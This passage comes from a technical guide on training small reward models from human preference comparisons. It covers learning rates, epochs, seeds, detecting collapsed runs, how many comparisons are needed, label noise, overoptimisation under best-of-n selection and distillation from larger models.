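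The meaning of "batch size" also varies. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, a batch of 64 means 64 prompts with all their ranked responses, or up to 2,304 comparisons. A developer who instead uses a batch of 64 single comparisons gets a much noisier gradient.

### Settings from published runs

The most recent recipe for models of this size comes from Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They fine-tuned five decoders with 70 to 410 million parameters separately on three kinds of text, then turned each fine-tuned decoder into a reward model by replacing its output layer with a linear head. They trained LoRA adapters and the whole head for only two epochs, to avoid what they call brittle reward patterns.

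A program made the rejected responses in these comparisons by cutting a text short, shuffling its sentences or swapping in a text from another prompt, so no person labelled them. Haque and colleagues used the same settings for all fifteen combinations and didn't tune them or repeat runs with different seeds. Their results show that these settings can work, but not that other settings would do worse.

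The table compares it with other runs. The *Command A* row covers the first of the two reward-training stages in *Command A* (2025), a report on a large commercial language model.

| Run | What it trains | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | Encoder, for classification | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 20 | 10% warm-up, linear decay |
| Zhang and colleagues | Encoder, for classification | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 3, or 200–3,200 steps | 10% warm-up, linear decay |
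| Pan | Encoder that reads both responses | 1.5–9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 1 | Linear decay |
| InstructGPT | Decoder, 6 billion parameters | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 prompts | 1 | Cosine decay to 10% |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Decoders, 0.5–10 billion | 0.5–5 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 1 | 20 warm-up steps, then constant |
| Huo and colleagues | Decoder | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 1 | – |
| *Command A* | Decoder | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 | 1 | Cosine decay |
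| Haque and colleagues | Adapters and head | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8, accumulated over 2 steps | 2 | – |
| Rane and colleagues | Head only | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 3 | Cosine decay |

TRL's documentation gives a default learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for reward models and recommends about 1 × 10⁻³ for adapters. The adapter rate is about 2,000 times the lowest rate that Ahrabian and colleagues tried.

AdamW's update rule explains much of this range. Each weight moves by about α per step regardless of the size of its gradient, so the change in the margin grows with the number of weights being trained. In the example above, training only a linear head at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can change the margin by at most 0.0077 per step, or 0.48 over 63 steps if every step moves it in the same direction. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, the limit is ten times higher. A low learning rate is enough when a hundred million encoder weights are trained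 as well.

Adapters need a higher learning rate for a related reason. In LoRA's product BA, B starts at zero, so after n steps at learning rate α, an entry of B has moved by at most nα. With a rank of 8 and entries of about 0.03 in A, a typical entry of BA is about 0.03 × √8 × nα, or 0.085nα. Full fine-tuning could move the same weight by nα, about twelve times as far. This fits TRL's advice to multiply the rate by ten for adapters.

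Haque and colleagues used a hundredth of the learning rate that TRL recommends for adapters. It may still have been enough because they also trained the whole head, and a text cut off halfway is easy to recognise. A developer training adapters on human judgements should also try higher rates. For full fine-tuning of an encoder, TRL's default of 1 × 10⁻⁴ is high, at five times the rate used in both BERT studies.

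Rounding can also erase the small updates that a low learning rate produces. Haque and colleagues trained their reward models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only seven bits after the leading 1. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00002 to a weight of 0.02 changes nothing. If the weights are stored in this format, many updates are lost without an error message. Mixed precision avoids this by storing the weights in 32 bits and using 16 bits only for the heavy computation. Zhang and colleagues checked that mixed precision didn't affect their results.

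### One epoch or twenty?

Sources disagree on how many epochs to train for. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for one epoch because more epochs quickly overfitted it, with an obvious rise in validation loss, but changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The *Command A* report describes a "catastrophic collapse" in performance on a second epoch over the same data. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) also stops after one epoch to avoid overfitting. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), one epoch is common practice, but several recent projects got strong results with two or more.

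Mosbach and colleagues instead recommend training on small datasets for 20 epochs, until the training loss is almost zero. Over 25 seeds on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, their recipe raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 67.3% and cut the standard deviation from 4.5 to 2.7 points. The baseline ran for three epochs and lacked the recipe's bias correction, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training. In another experiment, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Many runs failed when trained for three epochs, but only one failed across all three datasets when they trained for as many updates as on the full datasets. Accuracy was still lower than with all the data.

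Zhang and colleagues kept bias correction on and varied only the training length. With 1,000 examples, three epochs gave 96 updates. Choosing a length between 200 and 3,200 updates instead raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5% on MNLI, a larger task of the same kind as RTE, and from 78.6% to 81.4% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. The benefit mostly faded with more data, and on MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 3,700 examples, the score fell slightly, from 90.8 to 90.5.

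Some of the conflict disappears when one counts updates instead of epochs, because one epoch over a large dataset can contain more updates than 20 epochs over a small one. At a batch size of 32, one epoch over 30,000 comparisons has 938 updates, while a dataset of 2,000 comparisons needs about 15 epochs to reach that number.

Another part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. OpenAI saw validation loss get worse, while Mosbach and colleagues saw that accuracy did not. Both can happen in the same run. Suppose a model orders 70% of held-out comparisons correctly and every margin is 1 or −1. Its loss is 0.613. If more training triples all the margins, accuracy stays at 70%, but the implied probabilities become much worse and the loss rises to 0.949, above the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%.

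Results from reward models partly support this. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models favour long answers, used datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 examples and trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate five-epoch run, accuracy had not dropped significantly by the end. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained one of its reward models on a much smaller dataset of 6,821 pairs for up to 30 epochs, and used a development set to choose the best version.

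Training to zero loss is still bad advice for preference data. The BERT tasks mostly have clear answers, whereas a second competent judge would reverse about a quarter of the labels on the Reddit summaries. A reward model can only bring its loss on such labels to zero by memorising judgements that others would not share. For a few thousand comparisons, a sensible compromise is to train for several epochs, enough for several hundred updates, while checking held-out data regularly to decide when to stop.

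### Random seeds and early stopping

Two runs with identical settings can differ because the seed determines the head's starting weights and the order of the data. Even with the improved recipe, the standard deviation on RTE was 2.7 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so a two-point gain in one run is very weak evidence that a new setting is better. With five runs of each setting, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 1.7 points.

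Zhang and colleagues recommend five to ten runs with different seeds. With more runs, picking the one that scored best on the validation set eventually lowered expected test accuracy, because the choice overfit the validation examples. Settings should be compared by their average score across seeds rather than their best run.

Early stopping can select a checkpoint by chance when the validation set is small. Ahrabian and colleagues saved each model every 20 steps and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. With only 300 held-out comparisons and an accuracy near 65%, each measurement has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a one-point rise between two checkpoints may be chance. The final accuracy has to be measured on separate comparisons, because picking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy biases that estimate upward.

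The most accurate checkpoint can also differ from the one with the lowest loss, as the example with tripled margins shows. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n selection, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss is safer if the software will use the probabilities. If the best checkpoint by either measure comes early in a run with a decaying learning rate, the rate was still high at that point, so it is worth repeating the run with a schedule that ends there.

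### Signs of a collapsed run

A collapsed model gives nearly the same score to every response. Its loss settles near 0.693 on both training and held-out data, and its accuracy is near 50%, or 0% if all scores are exactly equal and the code counts only strictly higher scores as correct. TRL logs loss and accuracy, along with the average margin, which stays near zero, and the lowest and highest scores, which lie close together. By default, TRL logs every ten steps, which gives only about six lines per epoch for 2,000 comparisons at batch size 32, so a shorter interval is better.

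A run can have a held-out loss near 0.69 without having collapsed. The ELECTRA-large model that theblackcat102 trained on WebGPT had a validation loss of 0.69 but ranked 58.8% of comparisons correctly. At that accuracy, a model whose margins are all the same size can't get a loss below 0.678. If the training loss never leaves 0.693, the model isn't learning, but if it falls while the held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting.

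A quick way to test the setup is to train on 20 comparisons for a few hundred steps with dropout off. The loss should fall close to zero, because even random labels are easy to memorise with so few examples. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a bug, not the learning rate. Truncation may have made the two inputs in a comparison identical, or the weights may be frozen. Haque and colleagues found that some software silently marked adapter weights as untrainable when it loaded them for reinforcement learning. According to TRL, a developer who adds adapters to an ordinary decoder must also list the new head explicitly, or training will leave it out. Printing the number of trainable parameters before the first step catches both adapter problems.

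If the small test works but the full run collapses, the next thing to try is a lower learning rate or a longer warm-up, starting again from the pretrained weights. Continuing from the collapsed checkpoint is less promising, because Mosbach and colleagues mapped the loss between failed and successful runs and found a barrier of higher loss.

### A starting recipe

The settings below are for full fine-tuning of an encoder with 100 to 400 million parameters on about 2,000 training comparisons. "Tested" means that Zhang et al. or Mosbach et al. varied the setting when fine-tuning BERT-large on classification tasks. Their studies did not use preference data or newer encoders such as ModernBERT. "Customary" means that the setting is common but these studies did not compare it with alternatives.

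| Setting | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW with bias correction | Tested: far fewer failed runs |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵, then 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Tested |
| Batch size | 16 comparisons | Customary |
| Length | 5 epochs, or 625 updates | Tested that more than 100 updates help; 5 epochs is a compromise |
| Warm-up and decay | Linear warm-up for 63 steps, then linear decay to zero | Customary |
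| Weight decay | 0.01 | Tested: no noticeable benefit |
| Gradient clipping | Maximum norm of 1 | Customary |
| Precision | Stored weights in 32 bits, mixed precision for speed | Tested: no loss of accuracy |
| Checkpoint | Best held-out accuracy, measured about ten times per run | Customary |
| Seeds | 5 | Tested: 5 to 10 recommended |

Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, which stops one unusual batch from distorting the optimiser's running averages. A learning-rate search can start with the customary ranges, which are 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻³ for adapters and 2 × 10⁻⁴ or higher for a head on a frozen encoder.

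When computing time is limited, the learning rate and the number of updates are the settings most worth tuning. Testing three learning rates and two update counts, with two seeds per combination, takes twelve runs. The remaining seeds can go to the two best combinations, and weight decay can stay fixed.

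## How many comparisons are needed?

The recipe above assumes about 2,000 training comparisons. Whether that is enough depends on the task, the labels and how strongly outputs will be selected for high scores. Published results range from success with 100 comparisons to failure with more than 7,000. The two experiments that varied the amount of data most systematically used decoders and took their labels from a larger reward model, because human labels on that scale would have cost too much.

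### Where the figure of 2,000 comes from

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when software selects harder and harder for a learned score. Because this requires reliable judgments of a huge number of responses, they replaced human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. A generator wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10,000 for testing. They then trained GPT-3-type decoders with a scalar head and 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of the data.

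With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size had a loss barely better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster and ended up better. But larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to start learning. Gao and colleagues doubt this last finding, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of this set-up.

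They also tested whether the small datasets did poorly only because the optimiser took too few steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where 0.693 is chance. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, and responses selected with the resulting model had no higher gold scores than before. One pass over 8,000 comparisons takes as many steps as four passes over 2,000, but gave 0.655. If a model's margins were all the same size and its probabilities were accurate, a loss of 0.686 would mean it ordered about 56% of pairs correctly, and a loss of 0.655 about 64%.

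The OpenAI result doesn't necessarily contradict the BERT studies, in which longer training on small datasets helped a great deal. At a batch size of 64, four passes over 2,000 comparisons make only 125 updates, fewer than the several hundred recommended in those studies. Four passes were less effective than training on four times the data, but a longer, well-tuned run on 2,000 comparisons might still have worked.

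The threshold also depends on the models and task used. The base models were several years older than today's, and the instructions covered many kinds of work. However, the labels contained no human error, which should have made learning easier.

### How hard a score can be pushed

A developer who only wants to beat chance needs far fewer comparisons than one who wants to pick the best of 1,000 responses. The more responses there are, the more likely one of them has a high score because of an error in the reward model.

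One prompt in the OpenAI experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter reward model chose among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator. From ten candidates it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 candidates it picked a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for single prompts fluctuate like this, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

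To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection moves the output away from what the generator would normally write. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected response, take the logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its original probability, then average over the selected responses. The result is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as selection favours responses that the generator rarely produces. For best-of-n it is

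KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of this divergence. The average gold score, counted from the generator's starting level, then follows

R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd. It is zero at

d = a/(2b),

where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b). Selecting any harder lowers true quality, which is overoptimisation. At d = a/b, the whole gain has gone.

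The peak's position is very sensitive when expressed as a number of candidates. The table uses invented coefficients, with a = 1 throughout.

| Candidates n | d | Gold score, b = 0.25 | Gold score, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

Doubling b halves the distance to the peak, from 2 to 1, but cuts the best number of candidates from about 147 to about 6. With the weaker reward model, picking the best of 147 is no better than taking one response at random.

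The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions still fitted well when they tested it on up to 60,000. As the number of reward-model parameters grew, a and b changed smoothly. They changed less regularly with the amount of data, but more comparisons clearly gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand selection equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If so, validation loss gives a rough idea of how many candidates a small model can safely choose between.

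Random error alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A response whose learned score is s points above average then has an expected true quality of

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

above average. If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point is real. Selection wastes effort, but it never does harm. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. A small dataset is likely to suffer from both problems, since it leaves more noise in the scores and covers fewer kinds of response.

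For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b and a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning moves the generator much further in KL terms for the same benefit, so developers can't assume that a safe distance for one method is safe for the other. The penalty on drifting from the original generator didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It only stopped training sooner, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

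They also estimated the value of collecting labels in rounds and training a new reward model on fresh responses each time. If a and b stay the same in every round, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds bd log k to the final gold score. That assumption is doubtful for a small project, because three rounds of 1,000 labels, with each model trained only on the latest round, would leave every model below the threshold they found in the same experiment.

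### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) supplies the rule for data size that was missing in 2022. The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 decoders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as reward models. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot website and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained each reward model for a single pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used it for best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

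That peak gain grew as

c + k√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and c and k are fitted constants. Their values aren't in the text, but the rule still shows how quickly returns diminish.

| Comparisons M | √(log M) | Increase from the row above | Prompts | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.757 | – | about 7 | about 3 |
| 20,000 | 3.147 | 0.390 | about 67 | about 33 |
| 200,000 | 3.494 | 0.347 | about 667 | about 333 |

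The second tenfold increase adds 89% as much as the first but takes 180,000 new labels instead of 18,000, so each new label contributes about one eleventh as much. If the gain grew with √M, the second increase would add about three times as much as the first, which the data clearly rule out.

Aouad and colleagues explain the rule with a simple selection problem. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N random responses is then about σ√(2 log N) better than average when N is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a share p of those may be relevant to a new prompt. However well a developer uses the labels, they can't point to anything better than the best of these roughly 2pM responses. The gain is therefore at most

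σ√[2 log(1 + 2pM)].

A second limit on the gain is σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The lower of the two limits applies, so K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A team with 2,000 comparisons should therefore use far fewer candidates than a team with 20,000.

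The theory assumes that qualities are normally distributed, but the gold scores were skewed for the four prompts the researchers examined. The square-root rule still fitted the averages. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model with exact labels, it explained 99.2% of the variation between ten dataset sizes, while log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted that model slightly better. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger models when labels were exact. The choice hardly matters for planning, since log M would make the two tenfold steps equal instead of 100 to 89.

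Results at the lower end of the range need more caution. A batch contained 600 comparisons, all from two prompts, so the smallest dataset meant two prompts and one update. Data, prompts and training steps grew together, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the gain. The results are weak evidence about a dataset with 2,000 different prompts and several hundred updates. The measured peaks are also somewhat optimistic. A developer has no gold scores and has to guess the best n, but the researchers chose it using gold scores on the same prompts they used to report the gain.

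The labels in both experiments came from a reward model, not from people, so the results show how much data one reward model needs to imitate another. A person's preferences may be harder to imitate.

### What happened with human labels

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) is the closest counterpart with human labels. The researchers hired experienced annotators to compare two summaries for each of 5,000 Reddit posts. They then fine-tuned OPT-13B, a decoder model, on different amounts of this data and tested it on 500 other posts.

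| Training comparisons | Validation accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.4% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 67.2% | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 73.4% | 1.9 |

The model learned almost nothing from 100 comparisons, but 1,000 were enough for a clear signal, even though this is half the OpenAI threshold and the labels came from people. The model had advantages over those in the earlier experiment, since it was more than four times as large as the largest of them, had only one kind of text to judge, and used settings found by a systematic search. The benefit of the last 4,000 comparisons is less certain, because accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.5% on a smaller set of 200 posts that the researchers used for tuning.

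This model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a summary was excellent, and its probability of "Yes" served as the score, so it wasn't a scalar reward model in the sense used here. A version with an ordinary scalar head reached 71.8% with all 5,000 comparisons, which was within the margin of error of the yes-or-no model's result. A smaller OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 69.6% with the yes-or-no method. None of these models was an encoder.

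Accuracy above 70% didn't guarantee useful selection. When the 13-billion-parameter model chose among five rewritten summaries, its choice beat a random one 63.3% of the time, while the longest summary did so 65.0% of the time. Training on 5,000 human labels therefore gave no advantage over choosing by length here, although the same model clearly improved summaries when it picked the best of 64 from a different generator.

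The number of comparisons needed also seems to depend on the goal. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels for style and 60,000 for summarisation. Style is visible in almost every sentence, but the quality of a summary depends on what the source said, which a model has to work out afresh for every text. For the descriptive-prose task, their public code sets 4,992 labels and a batch size of 32, so a single pass takes 156 updates.

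*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes a failed attempt to use that public code to improve a small GPT-2 model that composed folk tunes in a text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the writer Gwern listened to pairs of tunes for more than 40 hours and collected 7,429 ratings, counting each tie twice. After 23 rounds of rating and training, he compared the tuned model's pieces with the original's without knowing which was which. He preferred the tuned version in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, which is no improvement but is too close to an even split to prove that the music got worse.

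Gwern suspects that he had too few ratings, but his account offers other explanations. He didn't search systematically for a good learning rate. He also added about 18,000 automatic ratings that marked broken or repetitive pieces as losers, so the reward model may have learned more about faulty notation than about music. The generator repeatedly collapsed into strings of the same few notes, which suggests that the reward model overrated them. The test shows that several thousand careful ratings don't guarantee a useful result, but because it covered the whole process, it can't show how accurately the reward model predicted his taste.

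With human labels, accuracy keeps improving at larger dataset sizes, but slowly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that each doubling of their Reddit data added 1.1% to accuracy, up to about 65,000 comparisons. If that means percentage points and the rate is constant, going from 5,000 to 65,000 comparisons adds only about 4 points. Llama 2's developers still saw improvement at 2.9 million.

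### Annotator agreement and label noise

Noisy labels raise the number of comparisons needed, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose every annotator picks the worse response in a share ε of comparisons, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Labelling errors also weaken the pattern the model should learn. If responses with some feature would win 60% of perfectly labelled comparisons and lose 40%, an error rate of ε shrinks the 20-point gap to 20 × (1 − 2ε). Random variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller gap equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Since (1 − 2ε)² equals 2A − 1, a developer can estimate this factor from the agreement rate A alone.

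| Agreement between two annotators | Implied error rate | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 70% | 18% | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 28% | 5.0 times |

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Scheurer and colleagues measured 70% agreement among their annotators, though on only ten posts. At these rates, 5,000 human comparisons carry about as much information as 2,000 to 2,300 error-free ones. This estimate is rough because annotators make more errors on close pairs and some disagreement reflects differences in taste.

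Shen and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some training comparisons. They used four public datasets and decoders with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the paper calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant". That description is too generous, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 89% of it means falling to about 62%, so the model loses about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

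The datasets were also large, with at least 30,000 examples. By the rule above, swapping 30% of the labels is like discarding 84% of the data. That would reduce 100,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 16,000, still enough for a decent model, but it would reduce 2,000 to the equivalent of only 320. A team with few comparisons therefore can't rely on this robustness.

Near-ties are a milder source of noise. If 75% of people prefer one response, about 12 independent votes are enough to put the result two standard errors from an even split. If only 55% prefer it, the same certainty takes about 400 votes. One label on such a close pair is almost no evidence of which response is better, but a mistake does little harm because the responses are nearly equal. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which puts most errors on close pairs. A third of the labels changed,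 yet the gain followed the same kind of curve.

Leaving out every close pair would be a mistake if the model is meant for best-of-n. The top candidates are often similar in quality, and a model trained only on obvious contrasts has no training examples that resemble them. Asking several annotators about each close pair costs more, but it shows whether the pair is a true tie or was judged carelessly.

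### Different prompts and useful pairs

Two datasets with the same number of comparisons can contain very different amounts of information. Five thousand comparisons could come from 5,000 prompts, as in the summary experiment, or from 17 prompts with about 300 pairs each, as in the 2026 study. The second dataset provides many contrasts within each prompt but covers only 17 tasks. Rankings also inflate the count, because all the pairs from one ranking share a prompt. Neither study varied the number of prompts while keeping the number of comparisons fixed, so neither shows how many extra pairs per prompt would make up for having fewer prompts. Still, a few pairs on each of many prompts is the safer choice for a model that will be used on new prompts.

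The number of comparisons needed also depends on how the two responses in a pair differ. Gwern compared unrelated tunes, which he later thought was a serious error. Ziegler and colleagues had compared continuations of the same opening, so the two texts in a pair differed only in the continuation. Gwern likens this to a study of identical twins, which needs far fewer participants than a study of unrelated people.

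Shen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared random training pairs with pairs whose two responses were less alike, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. The dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy for the 350-million-parameter model and made little difference for the larger ones. The findings are compatible because the two responses in each of Shen's pairs answered the same prompt, so even very different responses shared a topic, while Gwern's shared only the notation. For a small encoder, the most promising pairs are therefore clearly different responses to the same prompt, although the evidence comes from a decoder of similar size.

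### Narrow tasks and broad ones

A few labels for the right task can be more useful than many labels for a different one. Scheurer and colleagues trained one version of their yes-or-no model on 5,000 of their own comparisons and another on 90,000 that OpenAI had collected, again for summaries of Reddit posts. On the new annotators' judgements, the model trained on the small dataset scored 73.4% and the other scored 68.6%. On OpenAI's test data, the small dataset gave 61.9% and the large one 69.3%. The posts came from the same source, but the summaries came from different generators and the judgements from different people, and those differences were enough to outweigh having eighteen times as much data.

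In Shen's study of four datasets, training on 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset gave better RewardBench results than training on 140,000 of Anthropic's dialogues. Adding more data from the same source often did not raise the benchmark score and sometimes lowered it, but it did improve results on test data from that source. These gains were largest for the safety dataset, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling on average, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. A small encoder may therefore gain more from extra labels than the results for large decoders suggest.

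The theory behind the 2026 rule represents task breadth by p, the share of labelled responses that are relevant to a new prompt. M appears only in the product pM, so if a task becomes ten times as broad and p falls to a tenth, a developer needs ten times as many comparisons to keep the same upper limit on the gain. Nobody can measure p for a real dataset, so this relationship can help a developer think about breadth but can't be used to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

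### Why there is no universal minimum

The results gathered so far don't line up by number of comparisons.

| Task | Labels from | Model | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a launch pad in a game (Jelley and colleagues) | A program | Head on a frozen 103M transformer | about 100 | Over 90% accuracy |
| Reddit summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | People | 13B decoder | 1,000 | 67.2% accuracy |
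| General instructions (Gao and colleagues) | 6B reward model | Decoders up to 3B | 2,000 | Loss of 0.686, close to chance |
| Folk tunes (Gwern) | One person | Small GPT-2 | 7,429, plus automatic ratings | No better music |
| Factual answers, WebGPT (theblackcat102) | People | Four encoders | roughly 11,600 | 56.2% to 58.8% accuracy |

The last row, the only one with ordinary encoders and human labels, comes from an individual's model card, and its number of comparisons is an estimate. The encoders had more than ten times as much data as the summary model with 1,000 comparisons but did much worse, perhaps because of the limited world knowledge mentioned earlier. No number of comparisons in this range separates the successes from the failures. A threshold found on one task depends on how visible the preference is in the text, what the pretrained model already represents, how often the annotators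 agree, and whether success means beating chance or choosing well among hundreds of candidates.

A team can estimate how many comparisons its own task needs by labelling in stages. It could train on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, with each set containing the previous one, and average several seeds at each size. It should test every model on the same held-out comparisons, with enough of them to detect a difference of a few points. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, each doubling adds about the same number of points, and the team can weigh that gain against the extra labelling time. Scheurer's annotators took about a minute per comparison, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 would take roughly 34 hours. If accuracy has already levelled off, those hours are better used to check how often annotators agree or to try a stronger encoder.

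## What helps when no more comparisons can be collected?

A team that can't pay for more human judgements can still draw on other preference datasets or a stronger model. It can also choose more carefully which comparisons get its last few labels, remove labels that are probably wrong, and combine several reward models. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from experiments on decoders, and several of the experiments used labels from another model.

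### Training first on other preferences

Preference-model pretraining adds a stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on the small dataset. In this stage, the network and its scalar head learn from a large public set of comparisons on other subjects. Askell, Bai and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They built millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. They then fine-tuned decoders with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven smaller tasks, including the Reddit summaries and five tests of ethical judgement.

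With 500 comparisons, preference pretraining clearly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, though less. The lack of apparent benefit for smaller models is discouraging for an encoder with 400 million parameters. But the models tested were decoders from 2021, and their preference pretraining often had little in common with the final task, so the result is mainly a reason not to expect much from unrelated comparisons.

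The first stage can also teach the wrong ranking. Askell and colleagues replaced each pair, A preferred to B, with two simpler ones, in which A labeled "good" beats A labeled "bad" and B labeled "bad" beats B labeled "good". Compared with training directly on the rankings, this raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 comparisons and 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000. Their explanation is that a model that has learned one ranking must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks texts differently.

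Anthropic kept the extra stage of training on public comparisons in its next project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a tenth of the original pretraining learning rate for that stage and a hundredth for the human feedback.

Today a developer can get much the same effect by downloading a released reward model, such as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, and continuing its training. Unlike a plain encoder, it comes with a trained head, which the developer should keep along with its pooling rule and input format. The developer can also test the model on their own comparisons before any further training. If it ranks 65% of them correctly, it has already learned something relevant. At 50%, there is little reason to prefer it to the plain encoder, and a score well below 50% means that further training must undo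 errors. OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa-v3-large, which scored 38.5% on reasoning, would be a poor start for a model that judges mathematics.

Released models may also produce margins that are too large for the new task, which causes the same problem as a head with large starting weights. Dividing the weights and bias of the final linear layer by 4 turns a margin of −5 into −1.25 and cuts its loss from 5.01 to 1.50 without changing the order of the scores. The developer can fit the divisor, a single number, by minimizing the loss on the training comparisons.

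None of the studies here measured how much it helps to start from a released reward model when training a small encoder on a few thousand comparisons. A fair test would compare training from the released model with training from the plain encoder it came from, using the same data and several seeds for each.

### Copying a stronger model's choices or its scores

A large model, called the teacher, can label responses that no person has time to read, and a small model, called the student, can learn from those labels. This process is called distillation.

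The student can copy the teacher's choices. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a large language model rate each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. They labeled the response with the higher average as preferred and trained a reward model on the pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Copying choices works with any teacher, even one that only picks the better response, but it discards the size of the difference. A pair with averages of 4.75 and 1.5 gets the same label as one with 4.75 and 4.5.

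If the teacher gives numerical scores, the student can learn them by squared error. Let eₐ and e_b be the student's errors on two responses to the same prompt, that is, its scores minus the teacher's. Then

eₐ² + e_b² = ½(eₐ − e_b)² + ½(eₐ + e_b)².

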